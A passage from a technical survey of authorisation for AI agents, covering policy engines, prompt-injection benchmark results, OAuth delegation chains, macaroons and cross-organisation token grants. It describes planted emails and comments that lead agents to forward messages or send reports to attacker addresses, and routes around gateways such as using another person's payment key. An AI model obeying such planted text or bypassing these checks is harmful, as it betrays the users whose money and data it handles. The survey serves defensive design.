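A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Suppose Ana's first policy allows a payment of up to 200 euros to any supplier on her employer's list. Once the assistant has chosen a reviewer, the model generates an update that allows payments only to that company, and it takes effect at once. If a planted line causes the model to add a payee outside the list, the solver detects that the update expands the policy, and the change requires approval. But the solver can't detect when a planted line has steered the choice towards a bad supplier already on the list. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

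MiniScope works with the scopes that services already offer. It uses the agent's plan and the way broad OAuth scopes include narrower ones to look for the lowest-cost set of permissions that covers the plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles the remaining choices with a cost model, without addressing whether there is a single best answer. There may not be one. For example, Ana's assistant might find a document either by listing the names of all her files or by reading everything in one folder. Neither permission includes the other, so which counts as smaller depends on the costs assigned to them.

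*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) concentrates on what each permission covers. An application arranges its data in a tree, such as the years, months and days of a calendar, and supplies a function that works out which part of the tree each call needs. Permission to read January covers a call that reads 15 January, but not one that reads 1 February. Users can write the permissions themselves or have a model infer them from the task. In the most permissive mode, called YOLO, the system grants whatever the model infers and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" beyond the log it keeps.

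### Attack success and task completion

A gateway that refused every call would stop every attack, so a useful test must also measure completed tasks. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with tic-tac-toe and a flight booking instead of an attack benchmark. The table gives results for Conseca and Progent, followed by three more recent tests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with hand-written rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested their own gateways. ASB is a benchmark with ten simulated agent settings.

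| System | Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks; Gemini 1.5 Pro | No rate; one planted email | 14.0 and 12.0 of 20 |
| Progent, rules mostly from a model | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, rules from a model | ASB; GPT-4o | 70.3% and 3.9% | Little change |
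| Progent, rules written by hand (*Bounded Agents*) | AgentDojo; one model for both systems compared | 0% with Progent | With Progent, under attack: 59.7% in banking, 88.5% in office tasks |
| *aiAuthZ* | AgentDojo banking, 20 attack cases; two 2026 models | 0% and 0% | 100% and 80%, without attacks |
| *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* | AgentDojo calls replayed without a model | Blocked 523 of 588 attack goals | Allowed every call needed in 91 of 97 tasks |

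In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, a planted email asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. This is encouraging, but a single planted message is weak evidence of how Conseca would fare against a determined attacker.

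Progent's main results come from tests that approved every policy expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore could not block anything, and the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy stayed fixed throughout, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is manageable if the person reads them. On ASB, the attacks that got through mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too.

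The models in these tests are now old. Without any protection, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against the two 2026 models in *aiAuthZ*, even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that the models made in an attacker's favour, but its main measurable effect on this benchmark was the refused payment to a new payee. This is weak evidence that newer models don't need a gateway, because there were only 20 cases and the attacks do not adapt.

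*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, from November, tests what happens if a model obeys attackers. It sent the attackers' calls straight to the gateway. About 11% of the attack goals got through, because the rules allowed the calls they required. The test gave no result for another 361 combinations of task and attack, mostly because AgentDojo doesn't specify the calls those attacks would use.

These figures are hard to compare, since some measure completed tasks and others only whether the necessary calls were allowed. Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They would also count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users.

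### Routes around the enforcement point

An engine's answer protects Ana only if every route to the action passes the enforcement point, the request describes the action truthfully, and the rule says what its author meant. Zhou and Zhang express much of this in a formula. Let E be the effects that the controls let through, α(E) the same effects described in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ the effects that an approved policy P allows. The controls preserve the policy if

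α(E) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

A payment that bypasses the gateway is part of E even though no rule allowed it. If the assistant uses a colleague's payment key to contact the payment service directly, the engine never receives a request. Keeping credentials in the gateway, where the agent cannot read them, blocks the usual way of bypassing it, and MiniScope does something similar. The colleague's key would still work unless the payment service accepted payments only through the gateway.

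Enforcement can be missing by default or cover only some calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but did not authorise each call by default. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but the proxy cannot intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Dogwood's rules about past events don't control requests between a gateway and AgentCore-hosted software in a different AWS account or region.

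AC4A's protection for web pages has a different kind of gap, because the agent can see any part of a page that the configuration file does not list as needing permission. This default is practical for headings and logos, but if a redesign adds a panel of private data, the agent can read it until someone updates the file.

### Requests that misdescribe the action

A policy engine can apply a correct rule and still allow access it should block if the description of the call is false. AC4A relies on each application to report what access a call needs. If a calendar application reports that a call reads January when it actually reads through mid-February, an agent with permission only for January can also read the first half of February.

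Sharma and Grossman's sample code for a calendar shows how easily such a mistake can occur. It infers the type of action from words in the operation's name. "Create" and "add" indicate creation, "update" and "edit" indicate a change, and anything else counts as reading. The name `delete_event` contains none of these words, so an agent with read-only permission could delete appointments.

Units can cause the same trouble, because a rule compares numbers without checking their units. If Ana's employer writes the limit as 20,000, expecting amounts in cents, and the payment tool takes euros, the engine will allow a payment of 20,000 euros.

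A description can also become false over time. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The request looks the same, so the engine returns the same answer. They suggest giving each tool an explicit list of its effects, which someone would have to update whenever the tool changes.

Rules about past events also depend on an accurate record. InfoQ lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage among the requirements for using Dogwood. If the first of Ana's payments is lost from the record, the engine will calculate the wrong total from then on.

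### Rules that miss their author's meaning

Zhou and Zhang's formula takes the approved policy as given, so it does not test whether the policy is what Ana wanted. Analysis tools can find some errors. One of AWS's example policies uses "and" instead of "or", so it permits refunds only for customers who are both gold and platinum members. No customer can be both, and Cedar's analysis detects this error.

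Validation can't detect a rule that is sensible but wrong. For example, it would accept a limit of 200 euros per payment even if the author meant 200 euros in total. AWS acknowledges that its checks do not confirm that a rule "says what its author meant", and leaves that to the person responsible for the document.

In Dogwood, changing a single word in a rule can change what the engine allows. Suppose a company limits transfers to $5,000, and an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks. A rule that adds up attempts refuses the third, but it also counts payments that were refused, so a refused payment of 250 euros would use up Ana's whole budget before the assistant had spent anything.

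Rules written by a model can contain errors that a reader may miss. Conseca expresses its conditions as text patterns, and its sample rule for Alice looks for "alice" anywhere in the sender's name, so it would also accept "malice". If a pattern for Ana's client looked for "client.example" anywhere in an address, it would accept "client.example.attacker.net". Conseca's written reason for the rule might still be that the report may go only to the client, and Ana would probably approve it. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing the patterns with a simpler language, and rely on experts to check that each reason matches its rule.

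Approving individual rules may not be enough either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's control could predict what Conseca is likely to allow, then cause harm through a series of permitted actions. A confidential figure could reach Ana's client this way, because the rules allow the agent both to add it to the draft and to send the report.

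## Delegation chains and the narrowing of authority

A policy engine has to judge a request by the information it has about the parties behind it. Suppose Ana's assistant sends the draft out for review, and the reviewing agent calls a tool to check the sums in a table. When the tool requests that table from the file store, three delegations separate the request from Ana. These delegations form a delegation chain. The file store may need to check whose authority the request relies on, which agents passed that authority along, and whether any of them passed on more than it had.

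The reviewing agent belongs to another company, which causes further problems. To make the mechanics easier to follow, the examples below assume that every agent uses the authorisation server that Ana's employer runs.

### Impersonation and delegation

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguish impersonation from delegation. If the reviewing agent impersonates Ana, it has a token that identifies only her. The file store cannot tell the two apart, and its log might read:

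```
ana-4821 read draft-report
```

With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both of them:

```
review-agent, acting for ana-4821, read draft-report
```

An impersonating agent doesn't necessarily have all of Ana's access, because its token can be limited to a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. But if the agent downloads the draft 400 times overnight, the file store's log records the downloads as Ana's. The authorisation server may have its own record of the exchange, although the standard doesn't require anyone to know that impersonation is happening. The token may also contain a `client_id`, which is how the file store recognised the assistant earlier, but that claim identifies only one application, so it can't record a chain of them.

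Many companies have no delegation chain to record. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared API keys or on credentials inherited from people.

### Exchanging a token

Under RFC 8693, the reviewing agent would get a delegated token as follows:

1. The assistant calls the reviewing agent and includes an access token. Its `sub` claim identifies Ana, and its `act` claim, short for actor, identifies the assistant.
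2. The reviewing agent sends this token to the authorisation server as the subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf it is asking. It adds an actor token, which represents the agent itself. It can also specify the scope it wants and the service where it will use the new token.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party who is allowed to act for Ana. The server can check whether the reviewing agent is that party.
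4. The server issues a new token, and the reviewing agent presents it to the file store.

The new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "scope": "draft:read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "report-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

Ana remains the subject. The outer `act` claim identifies the reviewing agent as the current actor, and the nested one shows that the assistant acted before it. If the table-checking tool then exchanged this token for its own, the server could wrap both claims in a new `act` claim for the tool.

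If the reviewing agent sends no actor token, delegation is impossible and the exchange can only produce an impersonation token.

### What RFC 8693 does not require

The nested claims can show that Ana's authority passed through two agents, but they don't show that it shrank on the way. Jones and colleagues leave most of the safeguards to whoever runs the authorisation server:

- They suggest using scope to limit abuse, but never require the new token's scope to fall within the old one's. A server could accept a token for `draft:read` and return one for `files:read` without breaking the standard.
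- The server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both parties, even when it has received an actor token.
- A service must base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the file store may not refuse the reviewing agent because it distrusts the assistant.
- The exchange does not tie the two tokens together. Withdrawing the old token need not cancel the new one.
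- The server may accept requests from clients that do not authenticate themselves, in which case a thief could turn one stolen token into several others.

A request can also be broader than it looks. If an agent lists two scopes and two services in one request, it is asking for both scopes at each service.

A careful server can add all the missing rules as its own policy, and many probably do. But the token does not show the file store whether the server applied them. *Bounded Agents* distinguishes recording a delegation chain from narrowing it.

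### Attenuation

The missing rule is attenuation, under which each delegation may keep or narrow the authority received but never widen it. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that the party at hop i may take, with Ana at hop 0. Attenuation requires, for every hop,

Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ.

In Ana's chain, the permissions might be:

| Hop | Party | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana | Everything her job allows, including all her folders and purchases up to 2,000 euros |
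| 1 | Assistant | Read the two approved folders; write the draft and show it to the reviewing agent; pay up to 200 euros in total for the review; send the finished report to the client |
| 2 | Reviewing agent | Read the draft and comment on it |
| 3 | Table-checking tool | Read one table in the draft |

If the rule holds at each hop, then A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀, so the tool cannot do anything that Ana could not. Each hop's authority has to be compared with that of the hop immediately before it. Suppose the reviewing agent tries to let its tool read one of the approved folders. Ana and the assistant can both read that folder, so a check against Ana's authority alone would allow the grant. The reviewing agent cannot read it, so A₃ ⊆ A₂ fails.

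The rule allows an agent to delegate permissions equal to its own, so an assistant that passes all its permissions to the reviewing agent still satisfies it. Attenuation stops authority from growing along the chain, but somebody still has to decide how much authority each agent needs.

The sets must also contain actions rather than the strings that represent them. A draft extension to OAuth gives the example of narrowing "cart:read inventory:read" to "inventory:read:item:123". The newer string does not appear in the original pair, so a program that only compared strings would reject a valid restriction. The server must be programmed to treat permission to read the whole inventory as covering item 123.

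Spending limits cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant asks two purchasing agents to find a reviewer and gives each a limit of 200 euros. Each limit is within the assistant's own, but the agents can spend 400 euros between them. In general, bⱼ ≤ B for every agent j does not imply

b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the same failure with an agent that is authorised to buy one item but sends out two buyers. Their remedy is a shared record in which each buyer reserves part of the allowance before using it. Checking what remains and reserving it must be a single step, or both buyers could reserve the last item.

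### A server that checks every hop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add the rule that RFC 8693 lacks. Their draft dates from June 2026 and is an individual proposal, due to expire on 8 December. It keeps the `act` claim and adds a list called `delegation_chain`, with the most recent delegation first. With shortened identifiers, the record of the assistant's delegation to the reviewing agent could look like this:

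```json
{
  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "report-assistant",
      "delegatee_id": "review-agent",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1796470200,
      "scope": "draft:read",
      "operation_summary": "Review Ana's draft report",
      "delegator_signature": "...",
      "as_signature": "..."
    }
  ]
}
```

The assistant requests this token for the reviewing agent. Before issuing it, the authorisation server must confirm that the assistant's own token is valid and permits delegation, that the requested scope is within the assistant's, and that the reviewing agent is genuine and active. If Ana has never authorised this agent, or if the delegation involves something risky such as a payment, the server should normally ask her first.

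The server must sign every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation and the agent cannot later deny making one. Ana does not sign the record, so her place in the chain depends on the `sub` claim and, optionally, a reference to a stored record of her consent.

The file store checks the server's signatures, confirms that the chain is unbroken and verifies that nobody widened the scope. But the `scope` field is optional. If a record omits it and contains no other policy, the token shows only the final scope, so the file store can't check for widening itself and has to trust that the server did so when it issued each token.

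Comparing more detailed policies is harder still. If two rules each allow a payment below a fixed amount, the server only has to compare the amounts. But no program can always decide whether one policy in a general language such as Rego allows everything that another does. Liu and colleagues therefore let the file store rely on the server's signature as evidence that somebody checked. The server still needs a method of checking that works for its own policies.

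The draft's rule for confirming that a chain is unbroken compares the wrong pair of fields, and the draft's own two-hop example would fail it. A service should instead check that the party who received authority at one hop is the one who delegates at the next.

Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. At the recommended maximum of five hops, the chain could take up 2.5 to 5 kilobytes, and many web proxies accept only 8 kilobytes of headers. A server can keep the token small by issuing a short reference to the chain instead, but a service must then make an extra request whenever it needs to read the chain.

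### Macaroons

In the Delegation Chain draft, the assistant must return to the authorisation server for each delegation. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token restrict it without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code. To create a macaroon with the identifier id, the issuer uses its secret key K to compute

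s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

To add a restriction rᵢ, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

The holder then passes on the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. Suppose the assistant has a macaroon for reading files and adds "only the draft". The reviewing agent receives s₁ and can add "only the table on page 4" before passing s₂ to its tool. It cannot remove "only the draft" because that would require s₀, which it cannot recover from s₁. The file store has K, so it can recompute the whole series and confirm that the request satisfies every restriction.

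The file store never has to decide whether one restriction is narrower than another, because a request must satisfy all of them. If the reviewing agent adds "any file in the folder", the earlier restriction still applies, so the addition has no effect.

The assistant could still give the reviewing agent the original macaroon without adding restrictions. The cryptography prevents a recipient from widening the authority it receives, but doesn't force the sender to narrow that authority before passing it on.

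Prakash (2026) identifies another weakness in *AIP*: anyone who can check a macaroon knows the secret needed to forge one. This matters little if the file store issues and checks its own macaroons, since it gains nothing by forging permission to use itself. But if the payment service must also check them, it could forge macaroons that grant access to the file store.

CAPMAS, a September 2026 system by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, addresses the problem of how much authority to pass on. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects scopes by their meaning, then issues macaroons, tokens that later agents can only restrict further. This selection may depend on a model. If the model wrongly decides that a reviewer needs both folders, the macaroon will grant access to both, and later agents can reduce that access but have no particular reason to.

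### Signed blocks in AIP

Prakash proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which replaces the macaroon's shared secret with public-key signatures. It has a simple format for a single delegation and a longer one for chains, which is based on the existing Biscuit token format. In a chain, the user's system signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates then adds a block with narrower limits and signs it with its own key. Any service can check the signatures with public keys, so it does not need a secret that would let it forge a token.

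In one example, an orchestrating agent starts with access to all tools and a $5 spending limit. It gives a research agent access to search and browsing, with a 50-cent limit. The research agent then starts a temporary agent that may only search and has a 10-cent limit. When the temporary agent finishes, it adds a block reporting that it spent 3 cents. By default, nobody verifies this figure, so a dishonest agent could report any amount.

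Prakash tried 100 times to widen a token's tools, budget or expiry time, and both versions of the software rejected every attempt. In a separate test, Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each, and AIP blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the attacks but missed excessive delegation and delegation without a stated reason, because they have no field for either rule. These tests show that the software applies its rules, but the total of 600 exaggerates the evidence because it counts repetitions of the same six attacks.

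AIP adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, and the model took almost all the rest. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so the figures are weak evidence of how AIP would perform on busy networks.

AIP sets a spending ceiling for each token, but the verifier does not add up what an agent has spent. Prakash leaves that to the surrounding software. Delegating without contacting a server is fast, but it also makes a budget like Ana's harder to enforce, because an agent could make several copies of its token, each with the full ceiling, and no central record would show how many exist.

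A competing IETF draft on delegated authorisation applies a similar idea to OAuth. The authorisation server issues only the first token and ties it to a client's key. The client can then sign a further token, with its own restrictions, tied to another agent's key. The resource server checks the whole chain of tokens, including each token's restrictions, and requires proof that the caller holds the last key.

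### Sub-agents in AAuth

In AAuth, the parent agent obtains tokens for its sub-agents. If Ana's assistant started two helpers, one to read each folder, it would request their tokens from the issuer instead of signing narrower ones itself. The issuer could then see that both requests come from the same parent. This suits helpers that the assistant starts, but it suits the reviewing agent less well because that agent has its own operator.

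Hardt also gives each running agent its own identifier and signing key, so a service can tell the two helpers apart and neither can use a token copied from the other.

Unlike macaroons, which rely on calculation, AAuth relies on judgement. Its person server can assess whether a helper's access makes sense for the mission, so it could refuse a request that was narrower than the parent's permissions but still unnecessary.

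The approaches differ mainly in who sets the limits and what a service still has to trust.

| Approach | Who narrows the permission | What the service has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | The authorisation server, if its policy requires it | The server's unseen checks |
| Delegation Chain draft | The agent proposes a scope and the server checks it | The server's comparison of complex policies |
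| Macaroons | Whoever holds the token | Every other service that knows the secret key |
| AIP | Whoever holds the token | Other software to keep totals |
| CAPMAS | A scope selector first, then whoever holds the token | The selector's choice of scope |
| AAuth | The parent agent asks and a server decides | The server's judgement |

### Transaction tokens inside one service

A chain can continue after a request reaches the file store. The store may look like one service to the assistant but consist of a gateway, a search index, a virus scanner and a storage system. If each passed on the assistant's original access token, a compromised virus scanner could use it to read other files.

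Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describes tokens that preserve the identities of the user and the calling software, along with the authorisation context, during these internal calls within one trust domain. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds that the tokens are short-lived and contain fixed information about the call, and that each trust domain has exactly one logical service for issuing them.

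When the assistant asks for a document, the process could run as follows:

1. The gateway checks the assistant's access token, which covers reading files in general.
2. It requests a transaction token for this call. The new token identifies Ana and the gateway, and specifies that the operation is to read document 4471.
3. The gateway passes the new token to the search index, the scanner and the storage system, and keeps the access token to itself.
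4. The storage system compares the document it is about to release with the one in the token.

The transaction token is narrower than the access token because it covers only one document. The scanner cannot change the document number without invalidating the signature. But the permission does not necessarily narrow further between the scanner and the storage system. Prakash notes that the version for agents defines no rule for narrowing the permission from one service to the next.

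A proposed IETF extension covers several agents working inside the domain. At each handover, the issuing service replaces the token and updates the `agentic_ctx` claim but keeps the original `sub` and `act` claims. In a chain of exchanges under RFC 8693, by contrast, the outer `act` claim changes to show the current actor. Under the extension, a service that read only `act` could therefore attribute a later agent's call to the first agent.

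Transaction tokens are further along than the Delegation Chain draft. The OAuth working group's final call for comments, on version 8 (IETF, 2026), ended on 10 April, and version 11 followed on 30 July. But each token works only within a single trust domain, as O'Dell (2026) notes in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*.

### Can every service trace the chain to Ana?

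In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth handles one hop well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a delegation chain of several hops. Of the protocols they assessed, they rated only the workload identity standards ready for production, and those do not deal with authorisation.

Their description of longer chains as "completely unaddressed" goes too far. RFC 8693 is a published standard, and its nested `act` claims can list every agent between Ana and the file store. Prakash also overstates the gap by writing that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. If the authorisation server at Ana's employer fills in those claims, the token does record the chain, and the employer's file store can already trace a request to her.

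But the file store is then reading the server's record of the chain. No agent has signed that record, and nothing in the token proves that Ana agreed to the second delegation. The server may also omit the history. The conclusion therefore holds for a standard that would work at every service, whatever its authorisation server records.

In April 2026, McGuinness observed in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. That September, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which every important action could be traced to a person, kept within what that person had delegated, and challenged afterwards.

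None of the current proposals closes the gap. The Delegation Chain draft has the right parts, but it is a first version with an error in its central check. AIP has working software in two languages but no standard behind it. Transaction tokens may become a standard soon, but only for calls inside one domain. Even a complete chain of signatures would lead back to an account in Ana's name, and it would still be unclear whether she read what she approved.

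### When each agent restates the task

Agents pass on instructions as well as permissions, and they usually rewrite the instructions at each step. Suppose Ana asks the assistant for a report, a review costing at most 200 euros in total, and delivery to one client. The assistant might tell the reviewing agent, "Please check this report and correct any errors." The reviewing agent might then tell its tool, "Compare the table with the source data."

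The wording no longer mentions the budget or the client. This does no harm if the payment and mail services still enforce both limits. But "correct" changes the task from reviewing to editing, and "source data" refers to figures that Ana never said the reviewer could see.

Attenuation blocks only the request for source data. The reviewing agent has no access to the folders, so it cannot pass access to its tool, and the file store refuses the request. But the assistant is allowed to write to the draft, so it can let the reviewing agent write to it too. This satisfies the subset rule even if Ana wanted only comments. Narrowing guarantees that the reviewing agent has no authority the assistant lacked, but its authority may still differ from what Ana intended.

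The written explanations attached to a delegation chain do little to help verify an agent's authority. AIP requires a stated reason for each delegation but accepts any text that isn't empty. In the Delegation Chain draft, the agent and the server sign a summary of the operation together with its limits, so nobody can change one without the other, but nothing checks that the summary matches the limits.

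The draft's own example shows that a delegation's description may not match its policy. One agent delegates "cart operations" to another, which delegates a stock check on item 123 to a third. To a person, checking stock sounds like part of handling a shopping cart. But the first policy allows only an action called `cart_op`, and the second allows only `inventory_check`. Taken literally, the second policy permits an action that the first refuses, so the delegation widens the authority it was meant to narrow.

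Summaries can also lose the limits of an approval. If Ana approves sending the report to one client, the assistant may record this as "Ana approved the report", and another agent could treat that as permission to send it elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to the original evidence and to a record of what its source was entitled to decide. They consider this difficult once an agent has combined or rewritten statements from several sources.

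Information also travels back up the chain, where narrowing offers no protection. Surapani and colleagues separate the path of authority from the path of information for this reason. The reviewing agent can only read the draft and comment on it, but the assistant reads those comments and has permission to spend money and send mail. If a comment says the client's address has changed, the assistant may send the report to the new address, even though the reviewing agent never had permission to send anything and every token in the chain was narrower than the one before.

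## Authority that crosses organisations

For the delegation chain above, we assumed that every agent uses the authorisation server at Ana's employer, but the reviewing company runs its own. If the assistant orders a review there with a token from `employer-login`, the order will probably fail at the first check, because the reviewing company has no reason to trust the employer's signature on it.

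Even if it trusted the signature, it would still have to interpret the token.

| In the employer's token | What the reviewing company has to work out |
|---|---|
| iss: employer-login | Whether this server may vouch for anyone here |
| sub: ana-4821 | Which of its own customers Ana is, if any |
| client_id: report-assistant | Which application this is in its own records |
| scope: review:order | Which of its own permissions comes closest |

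The two companies also have different rules. Ana's employer cares about the 200-euro limit, while the reviewing company may care only whether the customer has an account and pays on time.

### Exchanging a token for a grant, and the grant for a token

One solution leaves each company in charge of its own tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, have the assistant obtain a signed grant from its own side and exchange it for a token on the other:

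1. The assistant finds the reviewing company's authorisation server, for example from a document that the review service publishes.
2. It sends its current token to the employer's server in a token exchange, and names the reviewing company's server as the destination.
3. The employer's server applies its policy and returns a JWT authorisation grant, which is a signed statement for the reviewing company's server.
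4. The assistant presents the grant to that server.
5. The reviewing company's server verifies the signature, checks that the grant names it as the audience, and identifies Ana. If its own policy allows the request, it issues an access token.
6. The assistant places the order with the new token.

The grant from step 3 might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "reviewer-login",
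  "scope": "review:order",
  "iat": 1796471940,
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The reviewing company might then issue this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "reviewer-login",
  "sub": "customer-93",
  "aud": "review-service",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

Either server can translate Ana's identifier. The employer's server could write `customer-93` into the grant, or the reviewing company's server could look up `ana-4821` in its own records. If that server cannot identify her, it must refuse.

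Step 5 works only if the companies have already established trust. The reviewing company can store the employer's public key or fetch it from an address that the employer publishes. The key lets the reviewing company check who signed the grant, but somebody there still has to decide whether this employer may issue grants.

The grant is a bearer token, so a thief could exchange it too. The one above lasts 60 seconds, as in the draft's example. The reviewing company can also accept each grant only once, or require the assistant to authenticate itself. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend naming a single server as the audience, because otherwise the reviewing company could present Ana's grant to a third company that also trusts her employer. They also advise the reviewing company against issuing refresh tokens, which could let the assistant keep ordering after Ana has logged out at work.

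The same exchanges can extend the chain to more organisations. If the reviewing company uses a third company's service to check tables, its own software can act as the client and repeat the process with the third company.

This is the most mature of the proposals for carrying authority across organisations. In October, version 17 (dated 19 July 2026) was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a proposed standard. But Schwenkschuster and colleagues deliberately leave much unspecified, including the format of the information that the servers translate.

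### When both sides trust one identity provider

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, fill in many of these details for one common situation. Companies often use single sign-on, which lets employees log in to many outside services with one work account. Suppose Ana's colleagues already log in to the reviewing company's website this way. Both the assistant and the reviewing company then trust the employer's identity provider, the server that handles these logins, and the process can rely on it:

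1. Ana logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives an ID token.
2. The assistant exchanges the ID token at the provider for an Identity Assertion grant, which names the reviewing company's authorisation server as its audience.
3. The assistant presents the grant to that server and authenticates as an application that the reviewing company recognises.
4. The server finds Ana's account, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

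Ana sees no consent page from the reviewing company. An administrator at her employer has already decided that the assistant may act for staff there, and with which scopes. The reviewing company can still narrow the request or refuse it.

This suits companies because administrators can set it up once for everyone. They have to connect the assistant, the identity provider and the reviewing company to one another. The provider also needs to know which `client_id` the assistant uses at the reviewing company, unless the assistant identifies itself with a web address that both recognise. If Ana has never visited the reviewing company's site, the company can create an account for her immediately, if its policy allows.

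On the open web, the two sides usually don't share an identity provider. If the assistant finds a freelance reviewer through a search engine, that reviewer has no reason to trust logins from Ana's employer. Parecki and colleagues also cover consumer identity providers, but the service on the other side must still trust the provider that signs the grant. For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as programs that run entirely on a user's device, they recommend the ordinary authorization code flow, in which Ana consents on the other company's page.

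The grant is already in commercial use, although its specification is unfinished. Version 4 of the working-group draft, from 21 May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November. An enterprise extension to Model Context Protocol that is built on the grant has been declared stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, and companies including Asana, Figma and Linear added it to their servers. Atlassian, which is testing it in a private beta, checks the grant from the customer's identity provider and then issues its own access tokens with their own scopes.

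This extension controls which applications can connect to which servers. InfoQ (2026) reports Ehsan Hosseini's argument that sensitive actions still need separate checks. An administrator can connect the assistant to the reviewing company without approving a 150-euro order.

The grant also does little for longer chains. The assistant cannot reuse it at a third company, and must get another from a provider that company trusts. The grant can identify the acting agent in an `act` claim, but Parecki and colleagues define no rules for checking the evidence behind that claim. They warn that an application could combine a valid token for Ana with one for an unrelated agent, and obtain a grant that overstates that agent's authority. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived, key-bound token to carry evidence of the chain into the next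 exchange. That June draft mainly covers services that share an identity provider.

### Who decides in AAuth's four access modes

AAuth is a new protocol designed for services that have never dealt with the agent using them. Any service can verify an agent's identifier and key, so the agent doesn't have to register first. In the August 2026 version, Hardt describes four ways a service can grant access.

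| Mode | Parties | Who decides what for Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | Assistant and reviewing company | The company decides, based on which agent is asking |
| Resource-managed | Assistant and reviewing company | The company decides, after any login, consent or payment it requires |
| PS-asserted | These two and Ana's person server | The person server decides whether to vouch for Ana and her consent; the company decides whether that is enough |
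| Federated | These three and the company's access server | The person server decides for Ana; the access server decides for the company and issues the token |

In the identity-based mode, the reviewing company learns who the assistant is but nothing about Ana. This mode could replace an API key for a service that bills the employer once a month. In the resource-managed mode, Ana goes to the company's own web page, where she can open an account and pay. The assistant's first request then also registers it.

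The person server does more in the PS-asserted mode, where it identifies Ana to the reviewing company and confirms her consent. The server and the company need no prior arrangement. The company must treat the same identifier from a different person server as a different person, so a stranger cannot take over Ana's account by running a person server that also calls its user `ana-4821`. But person servers may also supply an email address, and a company that matched accounts by email alone would lose this protection.

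The federated mode is the closest to chaining, because each side has a server that makes its own decision. Before it issues a token, the reviewing company's access server can request a payment, some action from Ana or more information about her. The review service checks the token when the order arrives.

In every mode, the organisation that issues the assistant's identity can also refuse to renew it, for example if the assistant's machine no longer meets the organisation's security rules. If a token lasts an hour, everyone who contributed to it can reconsider every hour. Hardt concludes that "no single party is the policy decision point". Dividing the decision limits the damage one careless server can do, but it may also make it harder to find out who allowed a bad order.

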